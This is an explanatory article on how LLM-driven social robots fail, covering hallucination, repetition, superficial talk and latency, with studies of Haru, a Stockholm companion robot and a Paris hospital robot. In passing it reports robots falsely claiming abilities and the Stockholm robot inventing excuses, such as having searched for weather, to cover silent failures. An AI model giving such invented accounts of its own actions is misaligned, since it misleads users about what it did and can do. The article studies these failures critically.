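# Hallucination, superficial talk and repetition in social robots driven by large language models

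## How a language model drives a robot's conversation, and how it can fail

A social robot is a physical robot whose main job is to interact with people through speech, gaze and gesture. Hospitals, care homes, schools, museums and shops have tried them. Pepper, a child-sized humanoid on wheels with a tablet on its chest, is probably the most familiar. For years, programmers wrote nearly everything these robots said. Around 2023, developers began connecting them to large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind ChatGPT. An LLM writes text one piece at a time and picks each piece based on what came before.

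A robot driven by an LLM can talk about almost anything, which scripted robots could not do. It can also state falsehoods in a pleasant voice, ask the same question four times, or joke with someone who has just had bad news. Research on these robots is new. For *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched the literature in July 2025 and found 86 studies that had tested real or simulated LLM-driven robots with people, most of them from 2024 and 2025.

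### One turn through the speech pipeline

Suppose a visitor asks a museum robot, "Where can I leave my coat?" In the most common design among those 86 studies, the question passes through a chain of separate programs called the speech pipeline.

The robot must first detect when the visitor has started and finished speaking. The low-cost research robot in *Botson* (2026) has a button that starts the conversation. Robots commonly treat a fixed period of silence as the end of a turn. Wang, Reisert and colleagues (2024), in *Ain't Misbehavin'*, set this period to three seconds for the tabletop robot Haru. The children's robot in *ELLA* (2026) waits 1.5 seconds, or half a second once a detector classifies the sentence as complete.

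Speech recognition then turns the recording into text, and the robot's software assembles a prompt. It begins with a persona prompt, which tells the model what character and role to play. Haru's persona prompt described an energetic young robot who loves electricity and fears water and magnets, and included five sample conversations. The software then adds the earlier conversation, which it has to send again each time because the model keeps no memory of its own between turns. The visitor's new sentence goes last, sometimes with passages that the software has looked up in a document collection (retrieval-augmented generation). Sometimes the prompt is longer than the model can take at once. *Conversations with Andrea* (2025), an account of an android that talked with museum visitors through ChatGPT for six days, lists 63 software errors from conversations that exceeded this limit.

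The robot sends the model's reply to a speech synthesiser, but it also needs instructions for moving its body. Botson's model returns a sentence and one label from a list of five emotions, and a small controller board acts on the label. Whenever Haru's model wrote an emoji, a program replaced it with a matching animation from a library of more than 140, choosing at random if several matched. A second, smaller model detected the emotion in each sentence and used it to set the tone of voice.

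Every stage adds to latency, the delay between the end of the user's speech and the start of the robot's. Andrea's median latency was 5.43 seconds, and its slowest step was generating mouth movements, which took 2.65 seconds on average. *A Framework for Low-Latency, LLM-driven Multimodal Interaction on the Pepper Robot* (Studerus, Zhong and Vonschallen, 2026) cites response times of 3.84 to 8.96 seconds for recent LLM robots, compared with the one or two seconds that people accept in conversation. With newer motion software, the humanoid in *RoboGesture* (2026) computes a second of gesture in about a quarter of a second, so speech recognition, the language model and speech synthesis now account for most of the wait. Long waits also disrupt turn-taking, the way speakers settle who talks when. *Personalized Socially Assistive Robots* (2025) traces both awkward pauses and interruptions to latency.

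One remedy is to replace the chain with a speech-to-speech model, which takes in audio and puts out audio. Studerus and colleagues built several of these models into Pepper. They save time and preserve the speaker's tone of voice, which is lost in a transcript ("I'm fine" in a shaking voice becomes plain "I'm fine"). However, developers have less control over the robot's exact wording.

A scripted robot has a microphone and a loudspeaker but no LLM between them. Its software matches the visitor's words against expected questions and plays the line that a developer wrote for the best match. It cannot invent a cloakroom that doesn't exist, but it can easily play the wrong line or have none to play. When a robot is operated remotely, a person listens and chooses its words. Researchers call this a "Wizard of Oz" study if the participant doesn't know about the operator. Mixed arrangements are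 also common. Wang, Xu and colleagues mention an experimenter who approved each LLM reply before the robot spoke it. Results from a robot supervised this way reveal little about the replies people would have heard from the model alone.

### Six kinds of bad reply

The examples in this table are fictional.

| Failure | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A fluent statement by the model that is false or has no support in its sources | "The cloakroom is on the second floor," in a building with one floor |
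| Obsolete information | A statement that was once true, or is typical, but is wrong at the time and place of the conversation | "We close at six," in a museum that has closed at five since January |
| False capability claim | A hallucination in which the robot says it can do, or has done, something it cannot do | "I've told the nurse and she's on her way," from a robot with no link to the nurses |
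| Repetition | The same sentence, or sentence pattern, returning when the conversation has moved on | A man has gone from his garden to his sore knee, and the robot asks again which roses he grows |
| Superficiality | Talk that stays at small talk, mirrors the user or asks questions without developing any subject | A woman may have to sell her house; the robot remarks that houses hold memories, asks how she feels, and does the same with her next sentence |
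| Socially inappropriate response | A reply that breaks the norms of the setting, whether or not it is true | A robot in a waiting room gives a patient the correct death rate for her illness |

A language model produces true and false sentences by the same process. If the prompt doesn't include the cloakroom's location, "on the ground floor, to your left" is still a likely continuation of the question, because cloakrooms tend to be there. Obsolete answers arise in much the same way, from training text that is out of date. Repetition builds up because each copy of a sentence in the conversation history makes another copy more likely, unless the developer sets a penalty against it. Superficiality is the hardest of the six failures to count, because a conversation can be superficial without any single sentence being wrong.

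### Errors that begin before the model

If the speech recogniser mishears the visitor's "coat" as "goat", the robot apologises, says that the museum admits only assistance animals, and suggests the farm park down the road. The reply is fluent and polite, and it answers the question the model received.

Turn-taking errors can do the same damage even when the transcript is accurate. Suppose a care-home resident says, "My sister used to visit me on Sundays," pauses for breath, and adds, "but she died in the spring." A robot that ends the turn after 1.5 seconds of silence sends only the first half to the model, then asks what the two of them like to do together. The second half may never reach the model, because Pepper cannot filter its own voice out of what it records, so the software of Studerus and colleagues mutes the microphone while the robot talks. Anyone reading only the log would blame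 the model for the tactless question.

The standard measure of recognition quality is the word error rate (WER). It adds up the wrong words (*S*, for substitutions), the missing words (*D*, deletions) and the added words (*I*, insertions), and divides by the number of words actually spoken (*N*):

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

The coat question has ten words. Suppose the transcript reads "could you tell me where can leave my goat please". One word is wrong ("goat"), one is missing ("I") and one is extra ("please"), so the error rate is 3/10, or 30%. The measure's weakness is that it counts every word equally. A transcript that only drops "could you" has a higher error rate (20%) than one that only changes "coat" to "goat" (10%), even though only the second changes the meaning of the question.

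Low rates of speech recognition errors also add up over a conversation. *Contextual ASR Error Handling with LLMs Augmentation for Goal-Oriented Conversational AI* (2025) examines Alexa dialogues from 2023. Recognition errors occurred in 4.1% of utterances but affected 18.2% of dialogues.

A stronger language model makes up for fewer speech recognition errors than one might hope. Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, ran 1,500 synthetic spoken questions through a recogniser at increasing levels of noise, then gave the transcripts to four LLMs along with a passage that contained the answer. The models kept about 96% of their score on the written questions when about 7% of characters were wrong, and about 67% when half were wrong. Stronger and weaker models lost roughly the same share. In one example, the recogniser turned "Qing dynasty"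 into "first dynasty", so the model received a question about a different dynasty's calendar. Adding a warning about transcription errors to the prompt did not help, and it made one model noticeably worse.

In the same experiment, a model that took audio directly beat a speech recogniser paired with a closely matched LLM at every noise level, by about six points on average in noise. Such models can still mishear words, though. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) includes a case where one identified the type of request correctly but replaced "rap" with "rock".

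### What a body changes

An LLM receives information about the room only through the robot's software, but people who talk to a robot with a face tend to assume it can see them. Suppose a woman holds up a photograph of her grandson and asks whether he looks like her. If the software doesn't send a camera image, the model receives only the question, and a very likely answer is "Yes, he has your smile."

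Sensor data has to reach the model in a form it can process. In the Pepper system of Studerus and colleagues, the model can issue a command to take a picture with the robot's camera, and a touch sensor produces a short text message saying, for instance, that the user has touched the robot's right hand. Because the camera does not stream continuously, the model receives no information about silent events in front of the robot between pictures unless another sensor reports them.

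The same gap exists between the model's output and the robot's actions. When a model writes "Look, I'm waving at you", the sentence enters the conversation history whether or not an arm moved. If the motor has jammed, or the robot has no arms, the next reply will carry on as though the wave had happened, because nothing in the text contradicts it. The error can remain uncorrected for the rest of the conversation. Studerus and colleagues deal with this by sending success and error messages back to the model. If an obstacle blocks the robot's path, their software also takes a picture automatically to help the model work out the cause.

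### The Haru pilot

The 2024 pilot with Haru provides an early turn-by-turn count of these failures. Twelve people, nine of them aged 18 to 30, each had three conversations of eleven exchanges with the robot on any subject they liked. Haru used a compressed version of Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, running on a desktop computer. Three people who knew the project then labelled all 396 turns.

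They found a fault in 68 of the robot's replies. Fifteen were hallucinations, such as wishing someone a happy birthday for no reason. In another fifteen, the robot repeated its previous line. In twelve, the model also wrote the human's part of the conversation, and sixteen replies were too long. The remaining ten ignored a question, misunderstood the speaker or broke an ethical norm.

Wang, Reisert and colleagues write that serious errors (ethical violations, hallucinations, repeats and speaking for the human) occurred in only 11 of the 396 turns, but their table gives 44. Since 44 is 11% of 396, the text probably reports the percentage as a count, and 44 is the figure to use.

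Speech recognition failed in 94 turns, more often than the model did. Many participants were not native English speakers. One mishearing, "choking" for "joking", led directly to an ethically unacceptable reply. Overall, though, the model made errors in 12 of those 94 turns (13%) and in 51 of the 295 turns with correctly recognized speech (17%), and a statistical test found no association between the two kinds of error. Most of the model's errors, including 13 of the 15 hallucinations, followed correctly recognized speech.

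That looks at odds with the Korean results, where recognition errors carried through to the answers, but the tasks differ. Missing a word matters little in free chat, since almost any friendly reply will do, while a factual question has one right answer and often depends on one noun. Mishearing should therefore cause more problems for a robot at an information desk than it did for Haru.

Participants still liked Haru, making 87 positive comments and 29 negative ones. The most common complaints were about problems with the model. Some people also found that the robot moved too much, a side effect of the model's frequent use of emoji. Haru also sometimes talked enthusiastically about magnets, which it was supposed to fear.

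### How often current models guess

Models have improved a great deal since Llama 2, but the best of them still differ widely in how readily they make up an answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions that only an expert could answer, across fields such as law, health and engineering. The model gets no search tools and is instructed to answer only if confident. A grading model then marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. On a question about the heating value of coal coke, for example, the correct answer is 24.8, "25" is partly correct, and "28.0" is incorrect.

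From these counts the firm works out what it calls the hallucination rate. As Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it, this is

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The hallucination rate is calculated only over the questions the model failed to answer correctly, so it does not by itself measure what share of all its answers are false. A model that answered 95 out of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly at the other five would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

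In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Google's models guess far less. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, reports 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, against 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the rest, or about 5% of all questions. Opus 5.5 has a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 48, which together with its 50% rate implies about 65% right and 17% wrong. Opus therefore gives more right answers than Carbon, but also more than three times as many wrong ones. Carbon's lower rate of guessing seems better suited to a robot that visitors will believe.

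These figures change quickly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on the earlier question set. The figures also do not carry over directly to a robot's small talk, which seldom involves technical details such as the heating value of coke. A robot's persona prompt may also lack the instruction to hold back when unsure.

Published robot studies lag well behind all of these models. The 86 studies in the review by Wang, Xu and colleagues predate August 2025, and even *Botson*, from February 2026, used GPT-4o, which was released in 2024. It would be a mistake to quote their hallucination counts as rates for a robot built now, because the counts come from older models. But switching to a newer model doesn't change a robot's silence rules, muted microphones or missing sensors.

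## A companion robot for older people in Stockholm

The people who chatted with Haru were mostly under 30. In *Between reality and delusion*, Irfan, Kuoppamäki and colleagues (2025) tried the same sort of open conversation with people over 65. They were developing a companion robot to ease loneliness in old age, and they wanted to see how well an ordinary language model would work with very little software around it. They ran two studies at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, both using versions of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. In autumn 2022, six people talked with the robot in English. The researchers then fixed what they could, and in March 2023 another 28 people talked with it in Swedish.

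The robot was Furhat, a talking head with an animated face projected from inside. One of the authors, Gabriel Skantze, co-founded the company that makes it, though the results do little to promote the robot.

### Six conversations in English

The six participants were aged 66 to 86 and spoke fluent English, though two made minor grammatical errors. They could talk about anything and end the conversation at any time by saying goodbye. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

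The robot stopped listening after 1.2 seconds of silence. The researchers had raised this from the factory setting of 0.8 seconds because older people pause more. GPT-3.5 then needed two or three seconds to produce a reply, during which the robot could not hear. Nothing on the robot showed whether it was listening, so people who had paused to find an English word carried on speaking, and the robot talked over them. This happened 14 times per conversation on average, or about once every 40 seconds.

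The model then had to respond to an incomplete sentence. One man began, "And... you asked what I like? Hmm...", and the robot stopped listening before he said "sports". It replied, "Yes, I am just trying to get to know you better," and asked what he did for fun.

Misheard words were less common, at fewer than four per conversation, but a single one could disrupt the conversation for a long time. When a woman told the robot that she read a lot and liked picking berries, the speech recogniser transcribed part of what she said as "see the locks". The robot asked her to explain what locks were. She said something about berries in the forest. "I don't know what a lock is," the robot answered, and asked again. "More about what thought?" she said, and the robot apologised for not understanding what she meant by "thought". She finally asked, "Do you want me to explain how to pick berries, or?" Later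 the robot cut off her answer about books after "I... am...", which gave it nothing usable to reply to, and it returned to the subject of locks.

The wrong word could come back because "locks" was now part of the conversation history in every prompt.

### The same answer twelve times

GPT-3.5 repeated an earlier reply word for word an average of 12 times per conversation. Typical repeats were "Thanks for sharing that with me" and requests to hear more about a subject. When the model returned an empty reply or the connection failed, the software picked one of five scripted phrases, such as "Could you repeat that please?" These scripted phrases added another 9.5 repetitions per conversation on average, and one woman heard 18 of them.

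The worst case began when a man mentioned swimming. The robot called it really great, said "I love swimming in the sea too", and asked what he liked best about it. It gave this exact reply twelve times in a row. The man reworded his answers, then gave different ones, but never asked for help. After an experimenter restarted the robot, it asked him six questions on different topics, with follow-ups, then repeated all six in the same order and the same words.

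This man heard 47 repeated replies. An average of 12 across six people means 72 repeats in total, so he heard 65% of them and the other five people heard an average of five each. Five is a better guide than 12 to what a typical participant heard, but it was still enough to annoy people. Two participants asked the experimenters for help, and one of them gave up after four minutes. Another advised the researchers, "Try not to repeat the same, exact same phrase."

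### How a model gets stuck

The version of GPT-3.5 in this robot was a text-completion model, built to continue a text with whatever was most likely to come next. Its prompt described the robot, gave the conversation so far as a transcript, and ended with the robot's name and a colon. Text that has started repeating, like a song's chorus or a printed form, usually goes on repeating, so if the robot has already given the same answer four times in the transcript, it is very likely to give it a fifth time.

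*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) measured the strength of this effect by pasting copies of a sentence into a model's input and tracking the probability that the model would write it again. Each copy made the next more likely, which the paper calls self-reinforcement. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), the probability that one model would write "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1 once the input contained enough copies of "Answer is A". Ten copies of a sentence made another copy much more likely in every model tested, and even one repeated word was enough to start the process.

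The effect is weaker for sentences that were improbable to begin with, such as strings of random words. But a polite companion robot says very probable things. "That's really interesting" fits after almost any remark, so it is highly probable the first time and becomes more probable each time the robot repeats it.

Bad input may make repetition more likely. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) describes repetition as a fallback for models that are uncertain about the next word. Smaller models tend to repeat themselves then, while larger and more extensively trained ones more often hallucinate. The Stockholm robot's model kept receiving cut-off and misheard sentences, so the silence timer may have caused some of the repetition. Irfan and colleagues did not test this.

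Self-reinforcement also affects much newer systems. Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026), in *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, studied speech models that listen and talk at the same time, which would let people speak without waiting for their turn. They inserted the word "purple" into what two of these models, Moshi and PersonaPlex, had just said, then counted how often it came back in the next 20 seconds. The more often they inserted it, the more often the models said it. When they played 40 recorded human conversations to the models, for up to an hour each, Moshi fell into repetition in 65% of them and PersonaPlex in 90%.

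### What a repetition penalty does

Developers can discourage repetition with two settings, the frequency penalty and the presence penalty. Before a model picks its next token (a word or piece of a word), it gives every candidate a raw score called a logit. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* gives the formula that adjusts the score $\mu_j$ of token $j$:

$$\mu_j \;\to\; \mu_j - c_j\,\alpha_{\text{frequency}} - [c_j > 0]\,\alpha_{\text{presence}}$$

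Here $c_j$ is the number of times the model has already produced that token, and the bracket equals 1 if the token has appeared and 0 otherwise. The frequency penalty therefore grows with each use, while the presence penalty stays the same after the first.

The Stockholm robot had a frequency penalty of 0.5 and a presence penalty of 0.6. Suppose only two words could come next, "swimming" with a score of 5.0 and "gardening" with 3.0. With no penalty, "swimming" has a probability of 88%. If the model has already used "swimming" twice, its score falls to 5.0 − (2 × 0.5) − 0.6 = 3.4, and its probability to 60%. After four uses, the score is 2.4 and the probability 35%, so "gardening" is more likely.

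The default frequency penalty is zero. Irfan and colleagues raised it only to 0.5 before the English study, because people who haven't heard the robot properly sometimes ask it to repeat itself. They kept it at 0.5 for the Swedish study to find out whether their other fixes would stop the repetition.

The robot gave the same reply twelve times in a row with a penalty switched on, probably because $c_j$ counted only the words in the current reply. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models that copies OpenAI's settings, counts this way. It treats earlier replies as part of the prompt, which the two penalties ignore. If OpenAI's service did the same in 2022, the count went back to zero at the start of every turn. The penalty could then stop the robot from saying "sea" five times in one sentence, but not from repeating the whole sentence in later turns.

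The numbers support this reading. The swimming reply contains the word "swimming" twice, so if the penalty had covered earlier replies, the word would have had a count of 22 when the twelfth copy began. Its penalty would have been 22 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 11.6, which divides the odds of choosing it by about 110,000, enough to break all but an extremely strong loop.

Irfan and colleagues recommend a higher frequency penalty for future robots. If the count restarts with each reply, a higher penalty won't help much with repetition between turns, and OpenAI warns that values near the maximum of 2 can noticeably lower text quality. A penalty that covers a longer stretch of the conversation makes more sense. Kim and colleagues penalised every word their models had used in the last 512 word tokens, and also changed how the models' memory discards old material. Together these changes cut the share of conversations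 with repetition from 65% to zero in Moshi and from 90% to 2.5% in PersonaPlex. PersonaPlex still fell silent for long periods in almost half of its conversations, down from 85%.

For robots that use text, a simpler option, also suggested by the Stockholm team, is to have the software compare each new reply with the earlier ones and ask the model to rephrase any that match. With GPT-3.5, the extra request would have added another two or three seconds of silence.

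### "Such an idiot robot"

Four of the six English-speaking participants found the conversation superficial. The persona prompt probably caused much of this. It described a robot that "tries to get to know more about his conversation partner" and their interests, and the robot did so by asking about favourite books, favourite films and hobbies, one after another. In one conversation it changed the subject five times, each time after only one or two follow-up questions.

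When people asked the robot's questions back, it gave little in reply. It told one woman that it had no favourite book or film, "and then the conversation gets weird", she said. At other times it adopted the other person's tastes, in sentences of the form "I love to... too". A woman who wanted to discuss a Nobel Prize winner in literature said she "would be very annoyed to have such an idiot robot at home".

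Repetition and superficiality overlap in these replies. "I love nature too" and "I love swimming in the sea too" follow the same pattern, but a count of identical replies would not detect it because the sentences differ. A penalty on repeating individual words would also do little to prevent it, since the informative words change each time.

### Changes before the Swedish study

The researchers changed a great deal in the five months between the studies.

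| | English study, autumn 2022 | Swedish study, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6, average age 78 | 28, average age 74 or 75 |
| Before the conversation | Five-minute demonstration | Two-minute demonstration and an hour of group discussion |
| Length | 4 to 13 minutes, ended by the participant | About 7 minutes, ended by a timer |
| Silence that ends a turn | 1.2 seconds | 1.8 seconds |
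| Sign that the robot has stopped listening | None | Red light under the head; the robot looks away while waiting for the model |
| Empty reply or failed connection | Robot asks the person to repeat | Software tries up to five times |
| Persona | Furhat, who gets to know people | Linda, an empathetic friend |
| Extra information in the prompt | Facts from earlier conversations | Date, time and place |
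| Model | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
| Robot's speech | Normal speed | 80% of normal speed |
| Frequency and presence penalty | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.5 and 0.6 |

The new persona prompt drew on the participants' complaints and on advice from an anthropologist studying robots in care homes. It described Linda as someone who talks about people's lives, emotions and relationships, asks open questions, and wants to hear about memories and family. Linda should also talk about "her own experiences" as a friend would. Renaming the robot Linda also helped because the speech recogniser kept writing "Furhat" as "for hat".

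The earlier robot stored facts about itself after each conversation and used them with the next person, so it asked people about subjects that previous participants had brought up. The researchers removed the feature, partly to protect privacy.

OpenAI had released ChatGPT, which used a faster model, in November 2022. Irfan and colleagues say they preferred the older type because ChatGPT tended to begin its answers with reminders that it was an AI without feelings or preferences, which they thought would spoil a friendly chat. With the older type, the robot would readily say that it loved the sea.

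### Twenty-eight conversations in Swedish

The main problems became much less frequent.

| Average per conversation | English study | Swedish study |
|---|---|---|
| Robot interrupts the person | 14.00 | 3.18 |
| Model repeats an earlier reply exactly | 12.00 | 0.75 |
| Model returns nothing | 9.50 | 0.54 |
| Robot misunderstands because of a mishearing | 3.67 | 0.22 |

Two people independently coded the Swedish conversations for 14 kinds of disruption. Their agreement was 0.17, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, compared with 0.53 when they coded topics. Irfan and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the long list of codes. They report the judgements of the more experienced coder, who had also written the definitions, so the counts in the table reflect one person's reading of the videos. That is probably good enough for identical sentences, which anyone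 can check against the robot's log, but it is less reliable for hallucinations, because the coder has to know things such as whether a restaurant exists.

As in the English study, most of the repetition occurred with one participant. The robot repeated itself an average of 0.75 times per conversation, or 21 times across 28 conversations. One conversation contained 14 of those repeats (67%), and the published figures imply four and three in the only two others affected. The participant in the first was talking about UFOs, and the robot kept asking, in the same words, why they thought as they did. When the participant asked the experimenter how to change the subject, the robot picked up the question and changed the subject itself.

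Without the worst conversation in each study, the average number of repeats still falls from five to about 0.25, so the improvement doesn't depend on those two people. However, the samples are small. Welch's t-test on the published averages gives a *p*-value of about 0.01 for the drop in interruptions, which means chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. For repetition the *p*-value is about 0.2, because the English average depends so heavily on one man. The Swedish conversations were also shorter, which left less time for problems, but interruptions per minute still fell by about 70%.

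The repair for empty replies worked only in part. After five failed attempts, the robot was supposed to say something like "I see!" or invite the person to continue, but because of a bug it said nothing while the red light went on and off. When people remarked on the silence, the model generated excuses, such as that it had been looking for information about the weather. Irfan and colleagues call these excuses "good repairs". They kept the conversation going, but they were false, because the robot had no way to look anything up.

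### Was the talk any deeper?

Irfan and colleagues classify about 70% of the talk in the Swedish conversations as informal or superficial, 21% as goal-directed (asking for information, advice or action) and 9% as deeper, or "involving". These percentages are almost certainly shares of topics rather than of conversations. No whole number out of 28 conversations gives the published 69.87%, but 109, 33 and 14 out of 156 topics give all three published percentages.

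The labels are also misleading because the classification comes from research on everyday speech. The informal or superficial group, which made up the 70%, includes childhood memories, family, friends and health as well as hobbies and the weather. The involving group, which made up the 9%, covers politics and relationships, but a complaint about the robot's eye movements would count too. The figures show what people talked about, but are little evidence of whether the robot had anything to contribute. They also can't be compared with the four out of six who called the English conversations superficial, because that was an opinion given in interviews.

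Other evidence suggests a modest improvement. The robot echoed people's tastes in only 10% of the conversations and otherwise offered its own opinions and suggestions. But the new persona was more passive. Participants introduced 71% of the topics, whereas the earlier robot had started most of them itself. Irfan and colleagues suspect that the words "active listener" in the prompt caused this. The robot stalled the conversation with remarks like "I understand" in five conversations and tried to say goodbye early in seven. Topics lasted 50 seconds on average.

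After the conversation, 46% of participants agreed that it had been interesting, and 57% did not want the robot at home. One weakness was that the robot was instructed to talk about "her own experiences", but the prompt did not supply any. Most participants wanted the robot to remember their conversations, and long-term memory could also make its talk less shallow.

### Which repair helped?

The improvements may not all be due to the repairs aimed at them. Irfan and colleagues write that the drop in interruptions shows the red light and the averted gaze were beneficial. Both may have helped, but other changes would also have reduced interruptions. In the English study, people often paused to search for a word in a foreign language, which they had less need to do in Swedish. The robot also waited 50% longer before taking its turn, and the researchers told participants in advance not to speak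 while the light was red.

The light also can't prevent the original mistake, because it comes on after the robot has stopped listening. A person who sees it will probably stop talking, so the robot won't talk over them, but the model still receives an unfinished sentence. This fits the finding that only 81% of the words people said reached the transcript. Most participants didn't seem to mind. The coder found interruptions in 24 of the 28 conversations, but 71% of participants agreed that the robot had not interrupted them. One man said he could miss the light because he looked away while thinking.

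With the longer pause of 1.8 seconds, people waited more than four seconds for an answer, because the model still took about 2.4 seconds to reply. Nearly half agreed that the robot was slow. Irfan and colleagues recommend replacing the fixed timer with software that predicts the end of a turn from the person's words, tone of voice and gaze.

Repetition is even harder to explain. The newer model may have been less prone to loops. Cleaner transcripts gave it fewer fragments to work with, and people who could speak their own language brought up more varied subjects. The frequency penalty can't have made the difference, because it stayed the same. To separate the other causes, someone would have to change them one at a time, for example by having the same people talk to the robot with the light on and with it off. The researchers were trying to build a better robot, so it was reasonable for them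 to fix everything at once.

Speech recognition is the clearest case, since most of the misunderstandings in the English study involved Swedish names or phrases. With a Swedish recogniser, misunderstandings occurred in only four of 28 conversations. The word error rate was still 35%, partly because it included words that people said while the robot wasn't listening. As with Haru, a talkative model could continue the conversation despite many lost words.

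### False answers once people asked for facts

In the Swedish study, the robot also gave false or obsolete information, a problem the researchers had not reported in the English study. This happened in 11 of the 28 conversations, up to three times in one conversation and about 16 times in all. The robot was wrong about a restaurant, a bus timetable, an opera and a television series. It also recommended an old film, exaggerated its own abilities, and told someone during a snowstorm that the weather was sunny.

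The error in the weather answer is easy to trace. The new prompt included the date, the time and the location, Stockholm, but no weather report, and the model's training data ended in June 2021. The model could therefore produce an answer that sounded local but had no basis in the current weather. Adding the current weather to the prompt would probably have prevented this error.

Improving the robot had, in a sense, exposed the problem. In the English study, the robot asked most of the questions, and people answered with facts about their own lives. The robot mainly expressed enthusiasm, with remarks such as "I love nature too" that nobody could check. In the Swedish study, people took the lead, and about a fifth of the topics involved asking the robot for information, advice or some action. When asked about a bus, the model gave an answer that only looked correct.

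The group discussions may have encouraged such questions, since the 28 participants spent an hour discussing what a companion robot might do before they tried one. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* (Irfan, Kuoppamäki and Skantze, 2024) reports that their wishes included a morning weather report, film suggestions, and a way to check facts when friends disagree.

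The English-speaking robot may also have hallucinated without the researchers recording it as such, because they added false and obsolete information to their list of disruptions only while analysing the Swedish conversations. They had recorded statements such as the robot's claim that it loves swimming in the sea as mirroring, although these are false by any ordinary standard. The change of model could also have contributed to the difference between the English and Swedish results, since there is evidence that more extensively trained models tend to hallucinate where simpler ones repeat themselves. But the questions had changed so much that they could explain the difference on their own.

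Half of the participants thought that the robot had answered correctly, and 61% neither agreed nor disagreed that they could trust it. A false weather report does little harm when people can check it by looking out of a window. But one participant who knew when a television series had been made began to doubt their own memory after the robot gave a different date.

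## An information robot in a Paris geriatric hospital

The Stockholm robot made up answers when people asked it about buses and restaurants. The robot at Broca Hospital in Paris was mainly meant to answer practical questions. Older people come to the hospital's day unit for memory tests and other consultations, often with a relative, and spend much of the day waiting. The EU-funded research project SPRING developed a robot that could tell them where the toilets were or what was on the café menu, and entertain them with jokes and quizzes.

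The robot, ARI, was a wheeled humanoid 1.65 metres tall with a touchscreen on its chest. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into a Socially Assistive Robot* (Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of its conversation software from May to December 2023. Ten patients talked with a mostly rule-based version between May and July, and 18 other patients talked with an LLM-based version from September. Their average age was 78. The Haru and Stockholm studies tested only LLM robots, so they could not show whether an LLM makes fewer mistakes than the scripted software it replaces.

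### From stored replies to a language model

The older software usually gave prepared replies. *Multi-party Multimodal Conversations Between Patients, Their Companions, and a Social Robot* (Addlesee, Cherakara and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team had to design the robot's jokes and quizzes specially. When a patient asked something unexpected, the robot offered a tip about what it could do, such as help with directions or the menu. It also responded to everything it heard, so it interrupted patients who were talking to their companions.

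The new software used Vicuna-13B-v1.5, a fairly small open model from 2023. The team ruled out models that run only on an outside company's servers, such as ChatGPT, because patients might mention private details. Vicuna was the best model the project's own hardware could run. Its prompt contained information about the hospital and statements that the model was not qualified to give medical advice and had no access to patients' records or appointments.

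The version that Addlesee and colleagues describe also handled pauses, which are longer and more frequent in people with dementia. The software first used the model to check whether the patient's sentence was complete. If someone said "Name a song by..." and stopped, the robot would ask "By who?" instead of answering the incomplete request.

The model ran on a project partner's server, which the robot reached over a dedicated 4G connection, according to *Socially Pertinent Robots in Gerontological Healthcare* (Alameda-Pineda, Addlesee and colleagues, 2024). When Blavette and colleagues describe the model as hosted locally, "locally" therefore means under the project's control rather than inside the hospital.

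The sessions took place in a quiet room near the waiting area, because the ethics approval did not allow the robot in the waiting room. A researcher explained what the robot could help with, and patients then asked whatever they liked.

### What counted as an error

Two of the researchers went through the videos and looked for four types of error.

| Error type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
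| Comprehension failure | The robot fails to interpret what the patient said or to give a meaningful reply | Silence, or "I don't understand" |
| Inappropriate verbal response | The reply is unrelated, incoherent or socially inappropriate | A patient asks the time of an appointment and the robot gives the hospital's opening hours |
| Incomplete utterance | The robot stops partway through a reply | "The toilets are on your left as you come out of ..." |
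| Technical error | The system malfunctions | The speech synthesis fails, the sound drops out or the screen freezes |

An "inappropriate verbal response" did not have to be rude. The reply about opening hours is perfectly polite, but it answers a different question.

The researchers counted errors per interaction. An interaction began when the patient said something to the robot and ended when the robot responded or failed to respond. For example, a patient asking "Where is the restroom?" and the robot giving directions would be one interaction. However, an interaction could run to several turns and contain several comprehension failures. Interactions lasted from 7 seconds to 3 minutes and 14 seconds. The term probably best describes one request and all the attempts to get it answered.

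The 28 patients had 130 interactions with the robot. The coders settled disagreements by discussion, with a third researcher as arbitrator. They could record more than one type of error per interaction. They counted an interaction as successful if the robot gave a relevant, coherent reply that dealt with the request.

### Fewer errors, and a new kind

| | Rule-based version (10 patients, 36 interactions) | LLM version (18 patients, 94 interactions) |
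|---|---|---|
| No error | 10 (27.8%) | 66 (70.2%) |
| Comprehension failure | 17 (47.2%) | 16 (17.0%) |
| Inappropriate verbal response | 13 (36.1%) | 14 (14.9%) |
| Incomplete utterance | 0 | 14 (14.9%) |
| Technical error | 4 (11.1%) | 11 (11.7%) |
| Successful interaction | 9 (25.0%) | 70 (74.5%) |
| Acceptability (6 to 30), average | 12.8 | 20.8 |
| Usability (0 to 100), average | 40.0 | 60.4 |

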